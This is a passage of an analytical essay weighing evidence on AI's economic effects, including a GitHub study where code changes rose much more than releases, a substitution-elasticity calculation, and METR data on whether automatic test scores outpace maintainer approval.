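Even good code may not lead to many more finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using records of when they used AI tools to compare adopters with similar developers who hadn't adopted them. Autocomplete raised the number of saved changes to code by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. However, MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

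Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong this effect is. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

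where $Y$ is output, $A$ is the part of the work that AI speeds up and $H$ is the part that still depends on people, all starting at 1. If $A$ rises by 180%, to 2.8, and $H$ stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited $A$ would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

A large gap between coding and releases could therefore arise even if the AI's code were perfect, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and release it. Poor code could also contribute to the gap, because it takes longer to review and fix. The number of saved changes is also a loose measure of useful work, since an agent may save more often than a person. The study can't separate these causes, so it is much weaker evidence of missing ability than Epoch AI's failed tasks.

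Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The finding about total use is even weaker evidence about ability, because people have limited time for apps and a good new app may mostly take users from an older one.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will matter more for the pace of AI's effects.

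The gap between checkable and open-ended work could plausibly grow, because a lab can use more computing power to give a model more practice wherever it has a way to check the answers. It can't do the same for research proposals if experts need days to produce each batch of reliable labels. Recent results fit this explanation. Within six months, AI went from occasional results on open problems to a third of the most-discussed ones, while the newest models still scored no better than chance at judging research proposals.

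The best reply is that this evidence establishes a gap much better than it establishes growth. To show growth, researchers would have to follow both kinds of performance over time on a comparable scale. METR came closest, since it graded the same fixes in two ways for five models. It measured how much faster scores rose under the automatic tests than under maintainer review:

| Data | Extra yearly gain under automatic tests (points) | Standard error |
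| --- | --- | --- |
| All models, adjusted for maintainers' inconsistency | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led when released, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx project only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The unadjusted trend is statistically significant, but the main adjusted trend falls just short of significance. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, and in scikit-learn, maintainers' approval rose faster than test scores.

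The percentage-point gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate can also grow without the models getting worse at writing code that maintainers want. Suppose maintainers always merge 40% of the fixes that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, the merge rate rises from 16% to 28%, and the gap grows from 24 points to 42. The share of passing fixes that maintainers accept is a better measure of whether code quality is keeping up with the pass rate.

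Open-ended work has improved too. Hong and colleagues report that when Anson Ho of Epoch AI earlier tried to hand his own tasks to AI, it failed all of them. In a later trial, models met most of the requirements, and they have taken over part of one job, though the two trials used different tasks and aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for original academic research, and judges the result interesting and useful. One selected example doesn't show how often the model can do this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on checkable tasks produces no wider ability.

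Progress is also uneven among checkable tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. So part of the apparent gap between checkable and open-ended work may come from what each lab chose to train for.

A fairer test of the chasm would give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks, including those that models have already learned to do. Experts would grade the results without knowing which came from people. The case for a growing chasm would be considerably stronger if the newest models, even with good instructions and a chance to revise, improved on older ones much less than they did in mathematics and code.
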